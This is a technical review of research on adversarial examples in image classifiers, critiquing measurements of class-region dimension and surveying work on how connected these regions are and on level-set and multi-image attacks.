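An attack with no limit on perturbation size can also start from random noise instead of a photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran many such attacks to estimate how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They conclude that networks confidently label vastly more images "cat" than people would, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. But their samples all came from gradient ascent, and every run for the dimension measurements started from the same kind of noise, so they directly measured a reachable set, meaning the images that gradient ascent can reach from those starting points.

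### From noise to a confident label

Each run begins with an image whose pixels are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Targeted PGD then raises log p_c, where p_c is the probability of the chosen class, until p_c exceeds 0.9. Each step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the only constraint is that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

Salvatore and colleagues call the set of all images with p_c above 0.9 the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To estimate its dimension, they collected up to a million images per class and used two measures.

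The participation ratio starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the images along their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with each other. It is

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, and variances of 1, 0 and 0 give 1. The ratio is a soft count of directions, and those with little variance add little to it. It does not depend on overall scale, so variances of 400, 100 and 100 also give 2.

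The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away about 83% of the time. This falls to about 15% in 20 dimensions and almost never happens in hundreds of dimensions. The estimate is the dimension that best fits the observed ratios. It is too low unless the number of images grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their values for networks as lower bounds.

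| Images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Reached on a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Reached on the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| Reached on a standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
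| Reached on CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell gradually as robust accuracy rose. On a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio still ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. ImageNet networks showed the same trend with the threshold lowered to 0.8.

CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Salvatore and colleagues required a score of at least 0.6. Noise scores about 0.25 and ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 with a simple caption, so the region they sampled leaves out typical photographs of what the caption describes. The region had about the same dimension for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

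Gradient ascent also had to move noise images farther on robust networks. The squared straight-line distance between the starting and final images was close to zero for the classes of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random images is 3,072/6 = 512.

### How much of the noise is left

If the attack barely changes the noise, the set of images it reaches will have the same dimension as the noise, whatever the shape of the region they lie in. The figures for standard networks fit this explanation almost exactly.

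A participation ratio computed from a limited sample comes out too low, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show. When every pixel is recorded, their formula reduces to

1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of images) + 1/(true value).

For pure noise, the true value is the number of pixels. A million CIFAR-sized noise images would score about 3,063, and a million ImageNet-sized ones about 130,800. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for standard networks. The CLIP figure is higher than a million noise images could score, so it probably came from a larger sample or an extrapolation.

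The nearest-neighbour estimates agree. Random images in so many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, and a rough calculation from the spread of those distances gives an estimate of about 480 for a million CIFAR-sized noise images and about 3,500 for ImageNet-sized ones. The reported lower bounds were 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and 3,450 for CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the images reached on standard networks had a flat frequency spectrum, like white noise.

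Moving images further from the starting noise can lower their participation ratio, a measure of dimension, even if the attack changes every network's images in the same few directions. Suppose each run adds a random mixture of the same ten patterns to the noise, in equal strengths on average, and ignore the limits on pixel values at 0 and 1. If the average squared length of the changes is 1, the participation ratio is about 3,060. It falls to about 2,140 when that average is 10, to 330 when it is 50, and to 120 when it is 100.

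The reachable set therefore depends heavily on the starting images. If every run began with a plain colour and the attack had no randomness, the three numbers that specify the colour would determine the final image, even if the class region filled half of image space. An attack on a standard network that began with photographs would change them so little that their participation ratio would probably stay close to 10.

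Salvatore and colleagues could separate the two effects by subtracting each starting image from the image reached and measuring the participation ratio of the differences. For a standard network, that would show how varied the successful directions are without counting the starting noise.

### Runs that stalled

Plain gradient ascent did not always reach the threshold. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum for the more robust networks. They also switched to Adam, especially for CLIP. Adam is an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by a running average of its past gradients. They do not report how many runs failed before these changes.

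They could not complete the sampling for dogs on a network by Cui and colleagues or for horses on one by Bartoldson and colleagues. Both networks are among the more robust of the 18. On another very robust network, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 133 and 140, well below the average of about 250 for such networks. Leaving out these classes may therefore have raised the two networks' averages and made the trend look slightly weaker than it is.

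If the network gives even one photograph of a dog a probability above 0.9, then the first of these stalls was a failure of the search, as in the unlimited attacks from natural images. Checking this takes one pass through the dataset. If no photograph scores that high, the region above 0.9 could be empty, because robust networks give an average probability of only 60% to 70% to the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly.

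Because of the repairs, the comparison between networks also mixes several attacks. Added noise tends to raise the participation ratio, and momentum can move an image further than necessary. Robust networks needed most of the repairs, so some of the difference between them and standard networks could come from the method.

Networks with gradient masking, such as those with k-winners-take-all, are missing because sampling them would have taken much more computation. On these networks, the reachable set is the least reliable guide to the adversarial set.

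### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class region of higher dimension fills more of image space and so lies closer to any given image. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point of a D-dimensional cube of images. Its expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

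The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, this term falls from about 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060.

The second term is the remaining distance to the ellipsoid's edge. Salvatore and colleagues draw the half-axes at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. At d = 3,060, √(d/6) is about 22.6, so the second term is about 11 and the total about 13. But they report about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid. The formula gives a lower value because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52.

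The squared distance falls by about 90% even with the larger figure, but the model describes real class regions poorly. With those half-axes, the full-dimensional ellipsoid has about 10^275 times the volume of the cube, so almost all of it lies outside the set of possible images. Salvatore and colleagues approximated the standard network's region by an ellipsoid and chose the half-axes to match the region's estimated volume. An ellipsoid can therefore be a very poor guide to volume in thousands of dimensions.

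The first term also assumes that the ellipsoid is perfectly flat in the missing directions, but a region where a network is confident normally has some thickness in every direction. If p_c is 0.95 at some image and the network's output is continuous, p_c stays above 0.9 for every sufficiently small change to the image. The region therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball, whether the network is robust or standard. In this strict sense, d always equals D and the first term is zero.

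### Dimension, volume and distance

A high participation ratio doesn't imply a large volume. A cube with sides of 0.1 has the same participation ratio as one with sides of 1, but in 3,072 dimensions its volume is smaller by a factor of 10^3072. The ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap, because only one class at a time can have a probability above 0.9. On average, each region therefore fills at most a tenth of image space, so they can't all fill most of it, although Salvatore and colleagues say a region of 3,060 dimensions does.

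A set can also be close to every image and still be small. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 that lie within one millionth of a multiple of 0.01 cover about 0.02% of that interval, yet no number in the interval is more than 0.005 from one of them. The short distances from noise on standard networks could therefore come from large regions or from thin ones that pass near every image.

Estimating volume requires another kind of sampling. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2023) proposes a sampler that estimates how a network's outputs are distributed over all possible images of a given size, including those no person would recognise. The sampler uses gradients to choose candidate moves because random pixel changes tend to leave it stuck among unrecognisable images.

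Gradient ascent can also move images far from the starting noise while the set it reaches stays high-dimensional. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" with a probability above 0.9 whenever its average pixel value exceeds 0.9. Gradient ascent from noise raises all the pixels equally and clips them at 1. It has to raise them by about 0.55, which moves the image a squared distance of about 590, as far as on the most robust networks. The pixels remain almost independent, so the participation ratio is still about 3,060.

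This region is also far from any ordinary dark image, since changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can't raise the average pixel value by more than 8/255. High dimension alone therefore doesn't make a classifier fragile. Salvatore and colleagues claim that a concept's dimension for the classifier must match its dimension for people, so they could reply that "bright" is high-dimensional for people too, whereas "cat" is not.

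But they estimate the human side of that comparison from photographs, and people recognise many cats that no one has photographed. People also still recognise a cat picture after faint noise is added, so the set of images they accept extends at least a short distance in every direction. The participation ratio is less sensitive to faint noise, but noise with as much total variance as the photographs raises it from 10 to about 40. Noise with four times that variance raises it to about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. Photographs alone don't show how much noise people tolerate, so that would have to be measured by experiment.

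An earlier measure by two of the same researchers showed the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through image space, each passing through a training image from another class, and used gradients to search each slice for an image with at least 50% probability of the chosen class. They took the dimension of the class region to be 3,072 − d, where d was the smallest slice dimension at which the search succeeded.

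By this measure, every CIFAR-10 class had more than 3,000 dimensions on a well-trained network. Across many models, higher dimension correlated with better resistance to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. More training data and wider networks raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it.

The two results don't contradict each other outright, since Fort and colleagues tested corruptions rather than adversarial attacks. Their search could also travel any distance within a slice, so even a distant region could count as high-dimensional. But both groups describe their result as the dimension of a network's confident region, and it is hard to say that robustness requires a low dimension when the direction of the trend depends on the measure.

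### The correlation with robust accuracy

Salvatore and colleagues have evidence for their case besides the ellipsoid. The dimension they measured varies between networks and was lower in more robust ones, although no one had trained the networks to lower it. Many earlier theories explained adversarial examples by the dimension of the input space or of the data, which is the same for every CIFAR-10 network and so can't explain why some are more robust than others.

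They also checked whether distances from noise predict distances from photographs. For the truck class, they repeated the ascent from photographs of other things. Networks with large distances from noise also had large distances from photographs, though the latter were slightly shorter. This is evidence that the link between robustness and distance is not limited to noise. But the test covered only one class and compared only distances, so it doesn't show that the dimension would be the same from another starting point.

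The link between distance and dimension is partly built into the method. Images that stay very close to the starting noise must have a participation ratio close to that of the noise. Moving far from the noise allows a lower ratio but does not guarantee one, as the "bright" classifier shows. The drop to about 250 on the most robust networks is therefore informative, because ascents from different noise images must have replaced much of the noise with structure they had in common.

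One likely reason is the form of the gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust networks generally have gradients with more recognisable structure, in line with earlier work. Steps along such gradients would add similar shapes to different noise images and so lower the dimension of the set of resulting images. Adversarial training could then cause both the robustness and the low dimension, without either causing the other.

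The threshold of 0.9 is another possible cause. Standard networks often give photographs a probability of 0.95 or more, but when robust networks classify a photograph correctly, their confidence is usually below 0.9. With a single rival class, a probability of 0.9 requires the target logit to exceed the other by about 2.2, compared with 0.6 for a probability of 0.65. An attack on a robust network therefore has to push the logits well past their usual values, which lengthens the path from the starting noise.

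Dividing all of a network's logits by 10 would leave its labels unchanged, but the lead needed for a probability of 0.9 would be ten times as large in the original logits. The attack would have to travel further, the measured dimension would probably change, and some regions might vanish. Matching the networks' average confidence on photographs before sampling would remove this difference.

Salvatore and colleagues never lowered the dimension directly to see whether robustness followed. Their results from the 18 networks support a prediction of their theory, but don't establish the title's claim that low dimension is necessary.

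### Recognisable samples and human judgement

Most of the images that gradient ascent reaches look like noise, but on the most robust networks a few low-dimensional classes produced recognisable animals, including deer at a participation ratio of 80. Salvatore and colleagues call these "sparks of alignment" between human and machine perception. Reaching a deer from pure noise is a harder test than the one Santurkar and colleagues used, because their blurry starting images already contained some of each class's statistics.

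The resemblance is limited even there. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions in which the reached images vary with those of photographs. On the most robust networks, the two sets of directions overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance, so a collection of images can have a fairly low participation ratio and still vary in very different ways from photographs.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested human agreement more directly. They used an image generator and a gradient-free search to make 1,008 images, each of which led two robust ImageNet networks to choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes. The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

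The four networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because whenever two networks disagree and a person picks one of their two answers, exactly one network matches. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, since these images were chosen to divide robust networks. Still, a network can resist small perturbations and place the boundary between two classes where most people would not.

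## Paths between images and the connectedness of class regions

Experiments on ordinarily trained networks have found little sign that the images assigned to a target class form separate regions. Such a split could explain stalled attacks if gradient ascent can't cross the gaps between regions, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to stall.

### Connected regions and rising scores

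A class region is connected if a continuous path joins any two of its images without leaving the region. An attack starts outside the target region, so it instead needs a path from the original image into the region that stays within the perturbation budget and never lowers the target's score.

The images within the budget fill a cube, so the straight line from the original image to any adversarial example in the cube stays within the budget. Whether short uphill steps can follow that line depends on the score.

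Suppose an attack may raise one pixel by any amount u from 0 to 1. The margin starts at −0.5, rises steadily to −0.3 at u = 0.2, falls to −0.4 at u = 0.4 and then rises to +0.2 at u = 1. Every u above 0.8 fools the classifier, so the adversarial set is a single interval, and the attack is allowed to use every value of u on the way to it. An attack with short steps still stops at u = 0.2, because the margin falls on both sides. An attack with steps of 0.45 would get past the dip on its first step and succeed on its second.

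With more than one pixel, a steadily rising path may exist and the gradient may still lead elsewhere. Let two pixels start at 0, let u and v be the amounts by which the attack raises them, each at most 1, and let the margin be

g = −1 + 0.2u + u² + 0.8v − 3uv.

If only u changes, the margin rises all the way from −1 to +0.2. But at the start, the derivative is 0.2 for u and 0.8 for v, so the attack raises both. Once v is large enough, the last term makes the derivative for u negative, and short steps take the attack to u = 0, v = 1, a constrained local maximum where the margin is −0.2.

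A region can also be connected as a whole but not within the budget. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) defines a set as path-connected within a bounded set K only if the connecting paths also stay in K. A horseshoe-shaped region fails that test if its two arms enter the cube of allowed images but its bend lies outside it.

### When network width forces a region to be connected

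Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that some networks can't have islands at all. Let the input have d numbers and let the hidden layers have n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_(L−1) units. Every class region is connected if the network meets three conditions:

- The layers never get wider, so d ≥ n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ … ≥ n_(L−1).
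- Each activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its outputs cover all real numbers.
- Each hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which here means that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the points that belong to a class satisfy one linear inequality for each rival class, so they form a convex set, which is connected. Inverting a strictly increasing activation function is continuous, so it keeps the set connected. Inverting the weighted sums replaces each point with the flat set of inputs that produce it. These flat sets are parallel and vary continuously, so their union is also connected. Repeating both steps for each layer shows that the class region in the input space is connected.

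A second theorem, for networks with one hidden layer of at most d units, drops the requirement that the activation function's outputs cover all real numbers, so it also applies to the sigmoid. Neither theorem covers ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, and Nguyen and colleagues constructed a small ReLU network with a disconnected region. The width limit is also tight, because a network they trained with two inputs and three hidden units, one more than the limit allows, produced separate regions.

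Most image classifiers are also outside the theorem because they have a layer with more outputs than the network has inputs. For example, a first layer that applies 64 filters at each of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image has 65,536 outputs, while the image has 3,072 inputs. The theorem implies that a network needs such a layer or some other exception to have islands, but not that wide networks have them.

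One of the paper's counterexamples also shows that an attack can succeed even when a class region is split into islands. Its layers have 2, 1, 2 and 2 units, so the network widens after its first hidden layer. Let s be the sum of the two inputs. The network predicts class 1 when s is above 2 or below −4, which leaves a strip between two class 1 regions. In the strip, class 1's logit minus class 2's is 0.5s − 1 for positive s and −0.25s − 1 for negative s. An attack that increases this difference reaches the region above 2 from s = 1 and the region below −4 from s = −1, if its budget is large enough. The direction is undetermined only at s = 0, where the two slopes meet.

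Nguyen and colleagues worry more about class regions being too connected than too disconnected. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 units on rotated copies of a handwritten 1. One class contained images turned by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction, and the other contained nearly upright ones. The theorem implies that this network must connect the two halves of the first class, and they found a connecting path through an adversarially altered upright digit. The network assigned every sampled image on the path to the first class with high confidence, although many looked upright, so the connected region contained adversarial examples.

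### Paths between images with the same label

For larger networks, researchers have searched for connecting paths directly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, start with the straight line between two images that have the same predicted label. If the line leaves the class, they take its midpoint. If the network labels that point differently, they add the smallest change that restores the label. They then repeat the procedure on the lines joining this point to each image. To check a path, they test points spaced about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original images, which could miss a very thin gap.

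They ran three experiments on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of images in each. One joined two photographs, another joined a photograph to an adversarial image made from a picture of something else, and the last joined a photograph to altered random noise. In all three, their evidence suggested that a path always exists. The paths had about ten intermediate points on average and were 0.01% longer than the straight line. A path with so little extra length can't stray from the line by more than about 0.7% of the distance between its ends.

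These results make it unlikely that adversarial images on such networks lie in regions disconnected from the rest of their predicted class. But the repair at each midpoint is itself a small adversarial attack, so paths on easily fooled networks should need only short detours. Adversarially trained networks, on which attacks stall most often, might need much larger repairs.

The class regions are not convex. Fawzi and colleagues found that a random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, and mixtures of more images did so less often. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified test images of ships stayed in the class, and that paths through other ship images connected every remaining pair.

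Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far the class score dips along such lines. They took 5,000 pairs of images that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, assigned to the same class, and recorded the highest cross-entropy on each line. The median of these maxima was 1.79 between two photographs, a class probability of about 17%, and 5.99 between a photograph and an adversarial image, or about 0.25%.

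In the examples Vrabel and colleagues show, a small detour avoided the dip. They optimised the worst point on the line, allowing only changes at right angles to the line. For two photographs, one such correction kept the loss low, apart from small bumps. For a photograph and an adversarial image, new dips appeared on both halves of the path, and they had to repeat the correction. They conjecture that images with the same prediction are connected even in untrained networks, simply because there are so many directions for going around an obstacle.

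A connected region could still have a hole through it, like a ring. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes by joining four images of one class into a loop and trying to fill it with a surface of images that all had the same label. If a surface fills the loop, any path along one side can be moved continuously to the other without leaving the class. They filled all 6,000 loops they tried on six ImageNet classifiers.

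Their method checks only a finite number of points. In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness step on their scale, but it missed smaller holes. On CIFAR-100, it filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks and 877 of 1,520 for untrained ones, whose outputs they adjusted to avoid nearly everything being assigned to one class. The other 643 loops may surround holes, or the method may have run out of refinement steps.

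None of these experiments reproduces an attacker's problem. The path-finding methods start from both ends of the path and work inside one class region, while an attacker starts from only the original image and has to enter the region from outside. Swaminathan and Akgün also allowed pixel values outside their normal range, and none of the studies confined its paths to a small cube around one image.

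The exact solver that Carlini and colleagues used gives more relevant evidence. In their most extreme cases, the straight line to the closest adversarial example began downhill, though a curved path might still have risen all the way. Researchers could test this on images where a solver succeeded and PGD failed, by bending the straight path to make its largest drop in margin as small as possible. If the drop vanished, the gradient had led PGD along the wrong path. If the drop remained after a thorough search, there was probably no rising path to that example.

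### Walking along a level set

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient to find directions in which the score does not change. Its level-set traversal starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a terrier, while the network's confidence in the goose class stays high.

At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient G of the cross-entropy for the source class and the difference D between the target image and the current one. It removes the part of D that lies along the gradient and moves by a small fraction η of what is left:

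move = η · [ D − (D·G / G·G) · G ].

The move is at right angles to the gradient, so to first order the confidence stays the same. But contours of equal confidence are usually curved, so a straight step leaves them. For example, a sideways step of 0.1 from a circular contour of radius 1 ends at a radius of about 1.005. To compensate, the algorithm adds a small correction, at most 0.002 per pixel, that raises the source class's probability. It stops if that probability falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

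On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues set η to 0.01 and ran 400 steps. They tested two ordinary networks and two that other researchers had adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255, using about 1,000 source images with five targets each. The table gives averages, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Confidence is the probability of the source class, and the line runs from the source image to the final image.

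| Network | Confidence at the source | Confidence along the line | Root-mean-square distance to target | Largest pixel difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.029 | 0.746 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.011 | 0.116 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.046 | 0.821 |

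The settings limit how close the images can get. If nothing obstructs the path, each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, and 400 steps leave about 1.8% of the original distance. Two images that start a root-mean-square distance of 0.4 apart would end about 0.007 apart, so the ordinary ResNet-50 barely obstructed the path.

The traversal itself can curve, but on most networks confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with arms that extend from a source image towards images of every other class. After a standard targeted attack on the ordinary ResNet-50, however, the median confidence dropped close to zero along the line from the attacked image to a real photograph of the target class, which agrees with the dips on GoogLeNet.

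The final image is also an adversarial example for the terrier photograph, since it looks like a terrier but the network classifies it as a goose. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the largest pixel difference between the two images is about 12/255, not far above common budgets. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it is about 190/255, so the results don't show that this network has adversarial examples within its budget of 4/255. The results may understate what the method could do, because it reduces the overall distance to the target rather than the largest pixel difference.

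An attack that starts inside the wrong class, like the one that finally broke ensemble diversity, avoids the climb that stalls ordinary attacks. Level-set traversal can still get stuck, however. If the target image lies exactly along the gradient, in either direction, removing the component of D along the gradient leaves nothing, and the sideways motion stops. Another part of the region may be closer to the target, but the algorithm cannot detect it.

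### One perturbation for many images

Fort (2023) estimated in *Multi-attacks* that the neighbourhood of a typical image contains about 10^O(100) high-confidence regions, meaning an exponent of order 100. If these regions were disconnected from one another, there would be too many for any attack or defence to search them all.

The estimate comes from attacking many images at once. Fort gave each image a random target class and used gradients to find a single perturbation that, when added to every image, made the classifier assign each one its target class. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 224 by 224 pixel images, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160 after 200 steps. The perturbations were well above the usual limit of 8/255.

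To turn this into a number of regions, Fort assumes that a perturbation moves each image into a confident region of a random class. With C classes, the chance of getting the right class for all n images is (1/C)^n. If each image has N regions around it and each region gives one chance, success requires

N · (1/C)^n ≥ 1, or N ≥ C^n.

For 1,000 classes and 100 images, N is at least 10^300.

The weak point is the assumption that each region gives only one chance. Suppose there are two classes and two images. The first image changes class when the perturbation raises pixel 1 by more than 0.5, and the second when it raises pixel 2 by more than 0.5. One perturbation can produce any of the four combinations of labels, so the formula gives at least four regions around each image, but there are only two, and each is connected. The formula fails because different parts of one region around the first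 image correspond to different regions around the second.

The error grows quickly with the number of images. If 3,072 images each depended on a different pixel in this way, the formula would give 2^3072, or about 10^925, regions around each image, when there would still be only two. Fort measured how independently one perturbation can control the labels of different images. The result is striking, but it is not a count of the regions around any one image.

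Fort uses "region" for any area where some class has a high probability, and he does not test whether two areas of the same class are connected. If all the areas of each ImageNet class are connected, as the path experiments suggest, image space contains at most 1,000 separate class regions. Fort also found a flat slice through image space on which the areas classified as "laptop" form the letters AGI. The letters are separate on the slice but may be joined outside it, just as the fingers of a hand look separate in a cross-section.

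For stalled attacks, how easily the search succeeded matters more than the estimate. A standard gradient method reached as many as 160 chosen classes with a single perturbation, so gaps between regions did not greatly hinder it on that ResNet-50. Fort could attack fewer images at once when he averaged the outputs of several networks. He did not test adversarially trained networks, on which even single-image attacks often fail.
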